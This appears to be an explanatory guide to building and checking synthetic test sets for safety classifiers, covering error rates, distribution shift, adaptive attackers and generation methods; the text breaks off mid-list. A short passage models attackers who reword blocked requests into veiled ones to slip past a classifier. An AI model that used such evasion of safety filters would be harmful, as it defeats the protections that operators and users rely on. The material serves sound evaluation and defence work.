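# Synthetic test data for classifiers: representing deployment and estimating missed cases

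## What is a synthetic test set, and how does it differ from synthetic training data?

A synthetic test set is a collection of labelled examples that a language model, template or simulator has produced and that a developer uses only to measure a classifier's performance. A classifier, such as an email spam filter, is a program that sorts items into categories. Safety classifiers for language models process what a user types or what the model replies, and flag harmful items.

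Most classifiers give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, and flag every item that scores above a threshold the operator has chosen. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more benign ones, so an error rate applies only to a classifier at a particular threshold.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 messages, 50 of them harmful and 950 benign. A confusion matrix sets what the items really are against what the classifier did with them:

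| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Six figures come out of it:

| Figure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | share of harmful items that the classifier lets through | 10 / 50 | 20% |
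| False positive rate (FPR) | share of benign items that the classifier flags | 38 / 950 | 4% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | share of unflagged items that are in fact harmful | 10 / 922 | 1.1% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | 40 / 78 | 51.3% |
| Accuracy | share of all items that the classifier gets right | 952 / 1,000 | 95.2% |

Medical papers report sensitivity (100% minus the FNR, so 80% here) and specificity (100% minus the FPR, so 96% here). Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall", and companies tend to advertise it as a "detection rate".

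The FNR and the FOR are easy to confuse because both count the same ten missed messages. The FNR divides them by the 50 harmful messages, so one harmful message in five gets through. The FOR divides them by the 922 messages that got through, so about one in a hundred of those is harmful. A vendor could accurately report either figure.

Suppose we lower the threshold so that the classifier catches 46 of the 50 harmful messages but also flags 95 benign ones. The FNR falls to 8%, the FPR rises to 10%, and precision drops to 33%, because only 46 of the 141 flagged messages are harmful.

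Accuracy is the least trustworthy of the six. A classifier that flagged nothing would score 95.0% on these messages, slightly below one that catches four in five harmful messages. The same problem arises in practice. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built small classifiers for two language-model applications at the bank JPMorgan Chase. One classifier had to spot off-topic questions. On this task, a small language model without special training reached an accuracy of 0.77, and the version they trained for it reached 0.76. But 154 of the 200 test questions (77%) were on topic, and the untrained model's scores are exactly what a model would get by labelling every question on topic. On macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, the trained model led by 0.66 to 0.44.

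### Why developers test on invented cases

The most direct way to fill in a confusion matrix is to have people label a random sample from the deployment population, meaning everything the classifier will judge in use. This is often impractical for safety classifiers. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers must read about a million messages to find a hundred harmful ones. A test set with only five harmful cases would be too small, because each miss would change the measured FNR by 20 percentage points.

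Scarcity is also the best argument for treating synthetic test sets as more than a stopgap. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on a real test set of tabular records and used it to produce many more records from small subgroups. The generated records gave better estimates of a classifier's performance on those subgroups than the few real ones did, because the generator could carry over patterns from the rest of the data. The researchers acknowledge that an imperfect generator adds its own errors, so they train several and use the spread between them to roughly estimate the size of those errors.

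Privacy is another reason to use synthetic test data. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, point to healthcare and banking, where rules can keep annotated records out of evaluation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries on invented prompts because a US government agency had to keep its knowledge classified and the company had to protect its users' conversations. Some material could not lawfully be held in a public collection. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, describes a system that searches an organisation's files for sensitive documents, and notes that nobody may redistribute collections of leaked credentials and that classified papers are by definition unpublished. A threat that has not yet occurred, such as an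 attack by an untried method, leaves no records to sample.

### The same distortion in training and in testing

Developers also generate data to train classifiers, which is the older use. Training data need not resemble the world, as long as the resulting classifier works better. A developer may raise the share of harmful cases from one in a thousand to one in two, or fill the set with odd and exaggerated examples. *Oversampling for Imbalanced Learning Based on K-Means and SMOTE* (2017) states that a resampling method succeeds if the data it produces improve a classifier's predictions.

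The bank's classifiers show how much this licence allows. To catch prompt injections (inputs that try to turn a chatbot away from its instructions), Lakara and colleagues trained on 500 harmless queries from real users and 500 machine-generated attacks. Because only the attacks were machine-written, a classifier could have learned only to tell machine-written text from human text, and it would still have scored perfectly on a test set built the same way. The researchers instead tested on 467 safe and 114 unsafe queries, all real and labelled by humans. The classifier's accuracy of 0.95 on these queries is good evidence that it had learned something about attacks.

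If a test set distorts the mix of cases found in deployment, it also distorts the reported error rate. For example, if half of the harmful messages in deployment are blatant and half are veiled, and the classifier from the confusion matrix misses 4% of the blatant ones and 36% of the veiled ones, its FNR is 20%. A developer who knows about this weakness generates 450 veiled messages and 50 blatant ones. This batch is sensible training data because it holds many examples of what the classifier gets wrong. Used as a test set, however, it produces 162 veiled misses and 2 blatant ones, for an FNR of 32.8%. Another developer uses the messages a generator produces most readily, which turn out to be 450 blatant and 50 veiled. The same classifier misses 18 of each kind, for an FNR of 7.2%.

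A synthetic test set can accidentally favour easy cases. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used language models to write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests originally written by people. The new items were often valid under the original annotation guidelines, but they were easier for models. A test set can therefore have a correct label on every item and still overstate a model's performance.

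Medical research provides a clear example of synthetic training data ending up in the test set. Researchers usually add rare cases with SMOTE, which creates new points by interpolating between real cases of the rare class. Careful users set the test data aside first and apply SMOTE only to the training data, as in *Investigating bankruptcy prediction models in the presence of extreme class imbalance* (2019). In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of applying SMOTE before the split instead. They drew 10,000 random points and randomly labeled 10% of them positive, so there was nothing to learn. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.48 with SMOTE after the split but 0.95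 with SMOTE before it, because points interpolated from the same originals were in both the training set and the test set.

They then rebuilt eleven published studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, most of which had reported near-perfect results. They could come close to the published figures only by making this mistake. With the steps in the right order, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.62. Oversampling only the training data raised the AUC in all eleven, though usually by only a few hundredths.

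Developers can check whether synthetic training data helped by testing the trained model on held-out real data, as in *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026). *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) argues that this judgment has no empirical basis without a test set from the target population. A synthetic test set is harder to check, because checking it directly requires real cases, and the lack of real cases was usually the reason for making it.

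### When one generator supplies both

A developer short of real data may generate one large batch, train on most of it and test on the rest. The classifier may then learn patterns specific to the generator, which the test items share even though none of them appear in the training set.

Such habits are strong enough to identify which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to distinguish between texts from five chat models. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and its accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. A safety classifier trained on harmful requests written by one model could therefore learn to rely on phrases that no real attacker uses, and a test set written by the same model would overstate how well it detects real attacks.

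The clearest measurements come from images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that a network trained on pictures from the generator SDXL Turbo recognised 99.2% of that generator's test pictures but only 10.3% of real ones. For another generator, Flux-dev, the figures were 95.5% and 19.3%. The same kind of network trained on real photographs recognised 73.0% of the real test pictures. Of the thirteen generators compared, SDXL Turbo had the best synthetic score and the second-worst real one. The paper's explanation is that synthetic pictures fall into classes too neatly, which is a slightly different problem from the network learning a generator's habits. Distinguishing the two would require a test on another generator's pictures.

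In extreme cases, a synthetic test set can completely miss a classifier's failure on real data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and real images with inverted labels. The classifier did badly on real data, and no selection process that relied on synthetic data alone would have detected this. Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, and the same experiments suggest that, with modern generators, error on synthetic data is at least a rough guide to error on real data.

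Dobrovolskyi's document classifier is a more ordinary case, with a training set that was 59% synthetic. It reached 95.0% accuracy on another 1,000 synthetic documents by the same author, who says that overlap between the two sets "cannot be fully excluded". It scored 93.8% on 500 documents from public datasets, but most of those came from collections that had also supplied training documents. On 100 medical transcripts from a collection kept out of training, its accuracy was 82.0%, while the underlying model without Dobrovolskyi's training got all of them right. The 18 errors put transcripts in the wrong sensitive category, so a filter that only separated sensitive documents from safe ones would still have caught them. For credentials, financial records and confidential papers, the only results come from synthetic documents.

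A similar bias can arise without any shared training data, when a model is evaluated on a test it wrote. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three leading models write translation tests in languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each model did relatively better on its own test than on the others', even when scored by an independent metric. The effect was weaker in languages with more training text, and it may not carry over from translation to classification. Maheshwari and colleagues looked for the same bias in tasks that included sorting user requests by intent, and concluded that smaller models slightly favour their own data while larger ones do not. Their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4o showed more bias than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the average printed for the larger Llama model is actually the sum of its six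 scores. With the correct average, the Llama pair also contradicts the conclusion, so only one of the three model families supports it.

Two precautions are easy to take. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), on tests of software that ranks job applicants, recommends that the generator and the model under test come from different families. Maheshwari and colleagues advise averaging over test sets from several large models. Neither precaution helps if the training and test cases are built from the same specification. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) documents this problem for synthetic Korean dialect. The evaluation measured the same list of dialect features that the training pipeline had inserted, and scores rose although no test item had leaked. A safety classifier runs the same risk when both sets are generated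 from one written list of harms. A kind of harm missing from the list will be missing from both sets, whichever model writes the sentences.

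## What does it mean for a test set to represent deployment?

A list of harms determines what kinds of item a test set should contain, but not how many of each. To choose those numbers, a developer has to describe the deployment population by specifying what unit the classifier judges, over what period, and at what point in the system.

The unit scored may be a prompt, a whole conversation, or a single action by an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks using software tools). *EMBGuard* (2026), on a filter for robots and other embodied agents, scores each step of a task separately. *DreamGuard* (2026) scores the task as a whole and counts it as flagged if the filter intervenes at any step. Scoring whole tasks this way can greatly raise the rate of false flags and lower the rate of misses. If errors are independent, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps flags 18% of harmless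 twenty-step tasks, and one that misses 40% of harmful steps misses only 6.4% of tasks with three harmful steps. In practice, errors within a task tend to occur together, so the true task-level rates lie somewhere between 1% and 18% for false flags and between 6.4% and 40% for misses, and a test on single steps cannot show where in those ranges they fall.

The period matters because traffic changes with school terms, product launches and the news. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that generates new synthetic test queries every week for an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software.

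Other filters may also act before the classifier does. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production filter for AI agents that runs only after the system has rejected over-long requests, so a test set full of very long messages would measure performance on inputs the filter never receives. An earlier filter can also make a classifier look worse. The classifier that misses 4% of blatant harmful messages and 36% of veiled ones would miss 20 of 100 if given 50 of each. If a keyword filter first stopped 40 of the blatant messages, the classifier would receive 10 blatant and 50 veiled ones and miss about 18 of the 60. Its FNR would rise from 20% to 31%, although the whole system would let slightly fewer harmful messages through.

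### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Write x for an item and y for its label, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for benign. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every pairing of item and label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The joint distribution of messages and labels can be factored in two ways. The first starts with the label, which is how most synthetic test sets are made. For example, a developer decides on 500 harmful and 500 benign cases, then has a model write messages of each kind. The second starts with the message, as when a reviewer draws one from real traffic and then decides whether it is harmful. Each kind of deployment shift is a change in one factor.

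In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose hostile users join a forum, and threats rise from one message in 1,000 to one in 50 but are worded as before. The FNR and FPR do not change, because each is an average within one class.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, a chatbot company might sign up secondary schools, doubling the share of chemistry questions. Any given question is as likely to be harmful as before, but the mix of questions is different. The new mix can change every error rate, because the distribution of harmful questions depends on the distribution of all questions: p(x | y = 1) equals p(x) p(y = 1 | x) divided by the prevalence, p(y = 1).

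In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For example, a platform may start banning advice on buying a certain drug, or a harmless word may become a slur. The classifier still treats each message as before, so some messages it was right to let through are now misses. The messages themselves may not change, in which case no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the shift. Van Breugel and colleagues define the other two shifts for synthetic test sets but leave this one out of their method.

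The definitions overlap for ambiguous messages, because label shift changes p(y | x) for them as well. If a phrase is ten times as common in threats as in benign posts, a post containing it has about a 1% chance of being a threat before the trouble on the forum and a 17% chance during it.

A synthetic test set usually differs from real traffic in several of these ways at once, and the effects can cancel. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review that covers detectors of AI-made images, notes that a new generator, an unfamiliar subject and later edits to the image test different weaknesses and can move results in opposite directions. It recommends reporting the result for the worst condition and the spread across conditions alongside the average.

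### Representative for which figure?

A test set need not match deployment in every respect, only in those that affect the figure a developer wants. At a fixed threshold the FNR is

FNR = sum over all items x of p(x | y = 1) × P(classifier lets x through)

Benign items do not appear in this. A set of 500 well-chosen harmful messages and no benign ones can give a sound FNR, and it gives no information at all about the FPR. The figures that mix the two classes also need the prevalence, written π here:

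FOR = π FNR / [π FNR + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)]

Precision = π (1 − FNR) / [π (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) FPR]

| Figure | What has to match deployment |
|---|---|
| FNR | the harmful cases |
| FPR | the benign cases |
| FOR, precision, accuracy | both kinds of case, and the prevalence |

The prevalence can come from somewhere other than the test set. A test set in which half the examples are harmful can therefore still be used to estimate the FOR, as long as the FOR isn't calculated directly from the test results.

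Synthetic harmful messages give the right FNR if the classifier misses the same share of them as of real ones, even if a person could easily tell the two apart. For example, a lack of typing errors in the synthetic messages does not affect the FNR if the classifier ignores typing errors. The same test set can also estimate one metric more accurately than another. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared a disease classifier's results on matched real and synthetic images and found that recall differed by under 1%, while precision and two composite measures differed by 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

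### Estimating a rate and looking for failures

Many synthetic tests are instead designed to find where a classifier fails. These stress tests do not need to match the proportions found in deployment, because one plausible, correctly labelled item that the classifier gets wrong is enough to show that a weakness exists. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes how testers can use synthetic images to vary one condition, such as weather or blur, while holding the rest constant, to find where performance degrades.

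Quoting a stress test's failure rate as an FNR is misleading. Suppose a developer writes 200 veiled requests in a rare dialect and the classifier misses 120 of them. This weakness is worth knowing about and fixing, but if such requests make up 1% of harmful traffic, they add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall FNR. That contribution can't be calculated without knowing their share of harmful traffic. A stress test that finds no misses is just as hard to convert into an FNR, because the testers may not have tried the kinds of requests the classifier misses.

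Van Breugel and colleagues use their generator to forecast how a classifier would perform if the population changed. They shift the distribution of one feature in a table of records, such as age, generate the other features to match, and measure the classifier's accuracy, repeating this for larger and larger shifts. This lets them estimate, for example, what the accuracy would be if users were ten years older. Reweighting a real test set to make the same estimate gives a noisy result if the set contains only a handful of older people. The forecast assumes that the other features relate to age in the new population as they did in the old one.

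### People who adapt to the classifier

People who want to get past the classifier change what they write when they see what it blocks. The distribution of harmful cases, p(x | y = 1), which this section has so far treated as fixed, then depends on the classifier, and a new threshold or a retrained model will change it again.

In the earlier example of 100 harmful messages, half blatant and half veiled, the classifier misses 20 overall and catches 48 of the 50 blatant ones. If the 48 people who sent those each try again with a veiled version, about 17 get through. The classifier has then missed 37 of 148 attempts, an FNR of 25%, and 37 of the 100 people have succeeded. The classifier is no worse than before, and the original test set accurately represented the first round.

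A tester can estimate the miss rate against a stated attack, one that specifies the attackers' knowledge, methods and number of tries. That population is well defined, but the tester chose it, and a cleverer attacker falls outside it. Researchers who design statistical checks for shift tend to exclude such attackers. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) state in *Failing Loudly* that their methods do not defend against worst-case attacks, and Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) assume in *Suitability Filter* that whoever supplies the data is not trying to fool the check.

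### Comparing a synthetic set with real traffic

For populations that don't change over time, the most direct check is to train a second classifier to tell synthetic items from real ones. Rabanser and colleagues split each set in half, train on one half of each and test on the remaining halves. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can do reliably better than guessing. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) measures the gap between two sets of texts in the same way and reports it as an AUC. The paper adds that the second classifier's design determines which differences it can detect.

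So a result near chance may only mean that the second classifier was weak. Levit and colleagues gave a language model 100 real queries and 100 synthetic ones and asked it which were which. It was right 54% of the time, and they conclude that it could not reliably tell them apart. But it had called nearly everything human, and recognised only 16 of the synthetic queries. When they told it what to look for, such as overly polished grammar, its accuracy rose to 65%. They attribute the gain to better recognition of human queries, but recall on those fell from 92% to 91%, while recall on synthetic queries rose from 16% to 39%. Nobody had trained this model for the task, and a trained classifier, like the one Sun and colleagues used to tell chat models apart, would probably do better. The human queries also came only from users who had left feedback, so they were not a random sample of traffic.

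A result well above chance is also ambiguous, since the difference may not affect the error rates. Rabanser and colleagues ran their checks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets are supposed to be a random split. The checks detected a shift because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which did not harm the digit classifier. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* warns that real and generated images may also differ in compression or metadata, and that a second classifier could separate them on that alone.

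A sensible follow-up, used by Rabanser and colleagues, is to label the items that the second classifier is most sure belong to the new population and check how the main classifier does on them. For a synthetic test set, this directs reviewers to the part of real traffic that the set covers worst. In Rabanser and colleagues' image experiments, labelling a hundredth to a thousandth of the total sample was enough to approximate the true accuracy well.

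#### Comparing scores

A simpler check needs no second classifier. The developer runs the classifier under test on both sets and compares its score distributions, for instance by the largest gap between the two cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). This was the best method overall in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison, which used simulated shifts in images, but it was much less sensitive when a shift affected only some of the items. With 1,000 items, it detected the shift in 84% of trials when all the items had changed and in 54% when 10% had changed. Increasing the sample to 10,000 items raised the 54% to only 66%.

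Comparing scores does not reveal the harmful messages that a classifier misses, which are the ones a safety team most needs to find. These messages get low scores, as benign messages do. If a new kind of attack always scores 0.02, its scores don't distinguish it from the thousands of ordinary messages that also score 0.02.

#### Measuring coverage

Developers can also ask whether the test set covers the topics and styles of real traffic in the right proportions. Levit and colleagues measure this without reading anyone's queries. A language model inside the protected system tags each interaction on features such as intent, formality, subject and desired output. Simple measurements like length and language bring the total to 21 features. Only the tags leave the system. For each feature, they measure the distance between the production and test set distributions, then divide it by the average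 distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the categories. The alignment score is one minus this ratio, so it is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when the test set is no closer to production than a random shuffle. The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to features that largely repeat one another.

They compared test sets for spreadsheet creation with one week of traffic from April 2026. The set that staff had built by hand over the product's lifetime scored 0.284, and a synthetic set scored 0.917. When they ran the assistant on both, a language model judge rated its accuracy 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-built set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. They take this as a sign that the hand-built set made the product look better than it was. That is plausible, since staff had chosen the queries to exercise the product's functions, but the comparison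 includes no score on real queries, which would show which set gave the more accurate estimate.

The 0.917 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the sampler that produced the synthetic set drew on the same production statistics that the score checks. A cruder sampler, which draws each feature independently and so produces combinations such as a legal document in a casual tone, still scored 0.897. The score is therefore little evidence that features occur together as they do in real requests. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* makes the general point that agreement on chosen statistics does not normally guarantee agreement on anything else. None of the 21 features records whether a request is harmful, which is reasonable for an office assistant. A moderation team would have to add such features, and could do so only for harms it had thought of.

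#### The missing harmful cases

Unlabelled traffic poses a larger problem for all of these checks, because it contains almost no harmful cases to compare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a developer compares the scores of 100,000 real messages with those of 100,000 synthetic ones mixed in the same proportion. If the synthetic benign messages are perfect and the synthetic harmful ones are all wrong, the two cumulative score curves can differ by at most 0.001. With sets of this size, a gap must be about 0.006 to be significant in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the usual 5% level. Detecting a gap of 0.001 would take about 3.7 million messages in each set. Looking only at high scores would help with the harmful messages that the classifier catches, but not with those it misses.

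Real traffic that is 99.9% benign is an excellent standard for the synthetic benign cases. A developer who compares the two can learn a good deal about whether to trust the FPR, but very little about whether to trust the FNR, because only 0.1% of the traffic is not benign.

### The Suitability Filter

Pouget and colleagues offer a more formal way to check whether a classifier's accuracy has fallen on new, unlabelled data. It starts with two labelled sets from the original population and an unlabelled sample from the new one.

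1. For each item in one labelled set, compute signals of the classifier's confidence, such as its highest class probability or the gap between its top two classes. Pouget and colleagues use twelve.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these signals how likely the classifier is to be right about an item.
3. Apply this estimator to the other labelled set and to the new sample, and average the predicted chances of being right in each.
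4. Test the hypothesis that the average on the new sample is lower by more than a margin m, which the developer has fixed beforehand.

If the test rejects that hypothesis, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which may mean that the classifier has got worse or only that the sample was too small. Requiring evidence of suitability is the right approach because an ordinary test for a difference would pass any classifier on a small enough sample.

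If a classifier's accuracy has fallen by more than m, the filter is guaranteed to approve it at most 5% of the time, or at most whatever other rate the developer picks as the significance level. This guarantee holds only if the estimator is calibrated on both populations, meaning that its average prediction matches the classifier's actual accuracy, or if the developer knows the size of the error and adjusts the margin for it. Nobody can tell from unlabelled data whether the estimator is calibrated on the new population or how large its error is. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that calibration cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions, and suggest that developers regularly label a small sample of the new data and correct the margin by the error they find.

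They made no such correction in their experiments, and the filter still did well. On satellite images, it never approved a classifier in the roughly 8,400 trials where accuracy had dropped by at least three percentage points, though it occasionally wrongly approved one after a smaller drop. On online comments labelled for toxicity, 93% of its decisions were right, but the old and new data in that test came from the same distribution.

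The filter has severe limits for a safety classifier because it addresses only covariate shift and tests accuracy. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the FNR jumps from 20% to 100%, accuracy falls by 0.08 percentage points, which is smaller than any practical margin. If the labelled sets are synthetic, the estimator has learned how confidence relates to correctness on synthetic items. The developer still doesn't know whether that relation holds for real items, which is what they wanted to find out.

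### Why the check needs real data from outside the generator

A developer with no new real cases might judge synthetic ones against the data that went into the generator. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh argue in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (July 2026) that this cannot work. They study synthetic training data in tables, such as records of patients with a rare complication. The usual check for such data finds the real record nearest to each synthetic one and counts the synthetic record as valid if that neighbour belongs to the rare class.

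The check is flawed because the two real records that SMOTE interpolated between, the synthetic record's "parents", are still in the data when the check runs. Often one of them is the nearest neighbour, so the synthetic record passes automatically. More data does not remove this bias. Hassanat and colleagues prove that the probability of a parent being the nearest neighbour stays above some fixed value however large the dataset grows, because the parents and the unrelated records get closer to the synthetic record at the same rate.

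Their remedy is to split the real data, generate synthetic records from one half and look for their neighbours in the other. To test this, they hid real records of the rare class, generated from the rest, and used the hidden records as the truth. Across four datasets and 1,040 combinations of method and class imbalance, the usual check understated the share of invalid records in 96% to 99% of cases. Its average error was between 0.13 and 0.59, depending on the dataset, compared with about 0.04 to 0.05 for the split version.

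They also give an argument that does not depend on SMOTE. In their example, a developer has 1,000 real messages and a generator that writes only about one obscure topic, which accounts for one real message in 100,000. In one world every message on this topic is harmful, and in another every one is benign. The chance that any of the 1,000 real messages touches the topic is at most 1%, so at least 99% of the time the developer has the same data in both worlds. Yet the generator's "harmful" labels are all correct in the first world and all wrong in the second. Generating more messages does not help the developer tell which world they are in. That requires new real data, something like 100,000 labelled messages.

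This worst case does not show that ordinary generators are often wrong. The argument also applies less strictly to text than to tables, because a person who reads a synthetic message about nerve agents can usually use knowledge from outside the dataset to tell whether it is harmful. But the reader cannot tell how often real people send such messages, or which kinds of message the generator never writes, so the argument still applies fully to those questions.

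The nearest-neighbour score is a poor guide for test sets, even in its corrected form. Hassanat and colleagues call a synthetic case invalid if it lies where the common class predominates. By that standard, between 18% and 84% of real rare-class cases are also invalid, depending on the dataset. A harmful message that closely resembles benign ones would count as invalid, although a test set needs some messages like that. A generator could improve its score by producing only clear-cut cases, which would make the test too easy.

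It is worth withholding some real data for checking. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* notes that checking takes far fewer real cases than training, perhaps hundreds rather than thousands. To estimate a false negative rate, though, those hundreds have to be harmful cases.

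## How are synthetic test sets made, and what do they tend to leave out?

A developer who cannot collect a few hundred real harmful cases has to make them. There are about six ways to do this, starting from an expert's examples, a list of harms, a sentence pattern, a table of real records, a simulated user or a real message. The starting point largely determines which part of the deployment population the test set can cover and where its labels come from.

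### Expanding an expert's examples

For its nuclear classifier, Anthropic relied on staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) who knew what dangerous questions look like. They spent a year probing the Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators and some example prompts. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some benign (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran the classifier on them, and the NNSA checked the scores against the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

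The labels come from the instructions given to the generator. Here experts also reviewed the results, which most developers can't arrange. But the prompts only cover cases similar to the examples. If the NNSA had left out a route to a weapon, perhaps because it was too secret to share, rewording the other examples would not have added it.

Rewording is still worth doing. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes unsafe requests from a public benchmark, generates variations, and shows that a model that refuses the original may not refuse the same request in other words. Variants of one seed do tend to pass or fail together, though, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians correct for this with

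effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of prompts, m the number of variants per seed, and ρ the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same seed. With 30 seeds, ten variants of each and a ρ of 0.5, 300 prompts give an FNR about as precise as 55 independent ones would. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), on detecting conversations that could cause psychological harm, splits its data by source case instead of by item, so that related items never end up in both the training and the test set.

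### Working through a taxonomy

A developer can also start from a written policy rather than from examples, divide it into topics and subtopics, and ask a language model to write prompts for each. *SafetyFlow* (2025) automates the list of topics as well, and produced 23,446 prompts across 265 subcategories, an average of about 88 per subcategory. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) combines content, style and perturbations of the text, and searches for combinations that produce an unsafe answer. Each prompt's label comes from the category it was written for.

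A taxonomy can reach harms that have never occurred, which no sample of traffic can. Its weakness is proportion, because generators tend to spread their output evenly and people do not. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared two sets of questions for a university chatbot in Warsaw: 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook had generated from the faculty's documents, and 322 that students had supplied in a survey. The three commonest topics made up 37% of the generated questions and 59% of the students'. Questions about thesis procedures were five times as common in the generated set. Generating more did not help much, since a random 165 of the generated questions already covered 93% of the topics that the full set ever reached. (The students were answering a survey before the chatbot launched, so their questions are only an approximation of real traffic.)

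Some cells of a taxonomy are also poorly filled because models tend to avoid writing certain kinds of harm. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, reports that this often affects the abuse they generate. One way to counter it is described in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, in which Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) add a vector to a model's internal activations to move its output towards a target behaviour such as toxicity. Stronger steering produced more of the target behaviour but less varied text. The method was intended for training data, and only 41 of the 136 settings tried gave a better classifier than ordinary prompting did. In a test set, the lost variety would mean that the FNR covers a narrower range of harmful messages than the label suggests.

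#### NodeSyn

Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, describe a more elaborate taxonomy method, developed at Google for testing chatbots on sensitive subjects.

1. A language model drafts two levels of topics under a concept such as self-harm, and researchers review them. Experts disagreed too often about a third, more specific level for anyone to write it by hand each time, so Rashid and colleagues trained a model on 2,576 expert-written examples to produce it. Reviewers who did not know which model had written what judged 88% of its output accurate, against 60% for the same model before training.
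2. A model with web search finds documents about each topic and extracts details such as the country and the social groups affected.
3. A template combines the topics and details with a type of user and a use case, and a model writes the query.

Queries that stop at the second level of topics are called L2, and those that use all three are called L3. Rashid and colleagues put both kinds to four unnamed chat models, along with queries from published human-written datasets and generic ones that a model wrote without the taxonomy. An automatic rater then judged the answers. Averaged over the four models, the failure rates were:

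| Source of queries | Medical advice with no disclaimer | Unsafe answer about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Generic synthetic | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn L2 | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn L3 | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The taxonomy clearly makes for harder queries than generic prompting does, and the third level adds a little more. For finding weaknesses, that is what one wants. (The self-harm figures need some caution, because human reviewers found errors in 8.6% of the cases they checked, which is as large as some of the differences.)

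A tester can raise the failure rate just by choosing harder cases, so a higher rate doesn't show that the queries are more representative. One of the chat models failed on 1.9% of the human-written self-harm queries and 9.9% of the L3 ones, and without a sample of what people actually ask, there is no way to tell which figure is closer to the failure rate in deployment. The human-written self-harm queries can't serve as that sample because they come from a study of suicidal posts on social media forums, where people may well write differently than they do to a chatbot.

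Rashid and colleagues also ran the self-harm queries through three safety classifiers. One passed 56% of the L3 queries as safe, compared with 14% of the human-written ones. The 56% is an FNR only if every L3 query was harmful, and the human reviewers had checked that the queries were about self-harm, not that they were harmful. Some of the queries are written for users such as researchers and healthcare professionals, and a nurse's question about the severity of an injury may be safe to pass.

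### Filling in templates

Before language models could write convincing prompts, testers wrote sentence patterns with slots. HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, is the best-known example. The pattern "I can't stand [group]" is hateful whichever group fills the slot, while "Nobody should say they can't stand [group]" is not. A person labels each pattern once, so label errors are rare. Failures are also easy to interpret, because if the detector catches a pattern for one group and misses it for another, the group's name must be the reason.

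Templates produce only sentences that somebody thought of, usually singly and with no surrounding text. Van Breugel and colleagues add that templates take a lot of human labour, and offer their own method partly as an alternative.

### Fitting a generative model to real data

That method, which van Breugel and colleagues call 3S Testing, fits a generator to the real test set and tests the classifier on the generator's output. It works on tables, where each record has named features such as age, plus a label. Here x_c denotes the features the tester wants to control, and x_r denotes everything else, including the label.

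1. Train a conditional generator on the real test set, so that it learns p(x_r | x_c). Van Breugel and colleagues mostly use CTGAN, a neural network that produces table rows.
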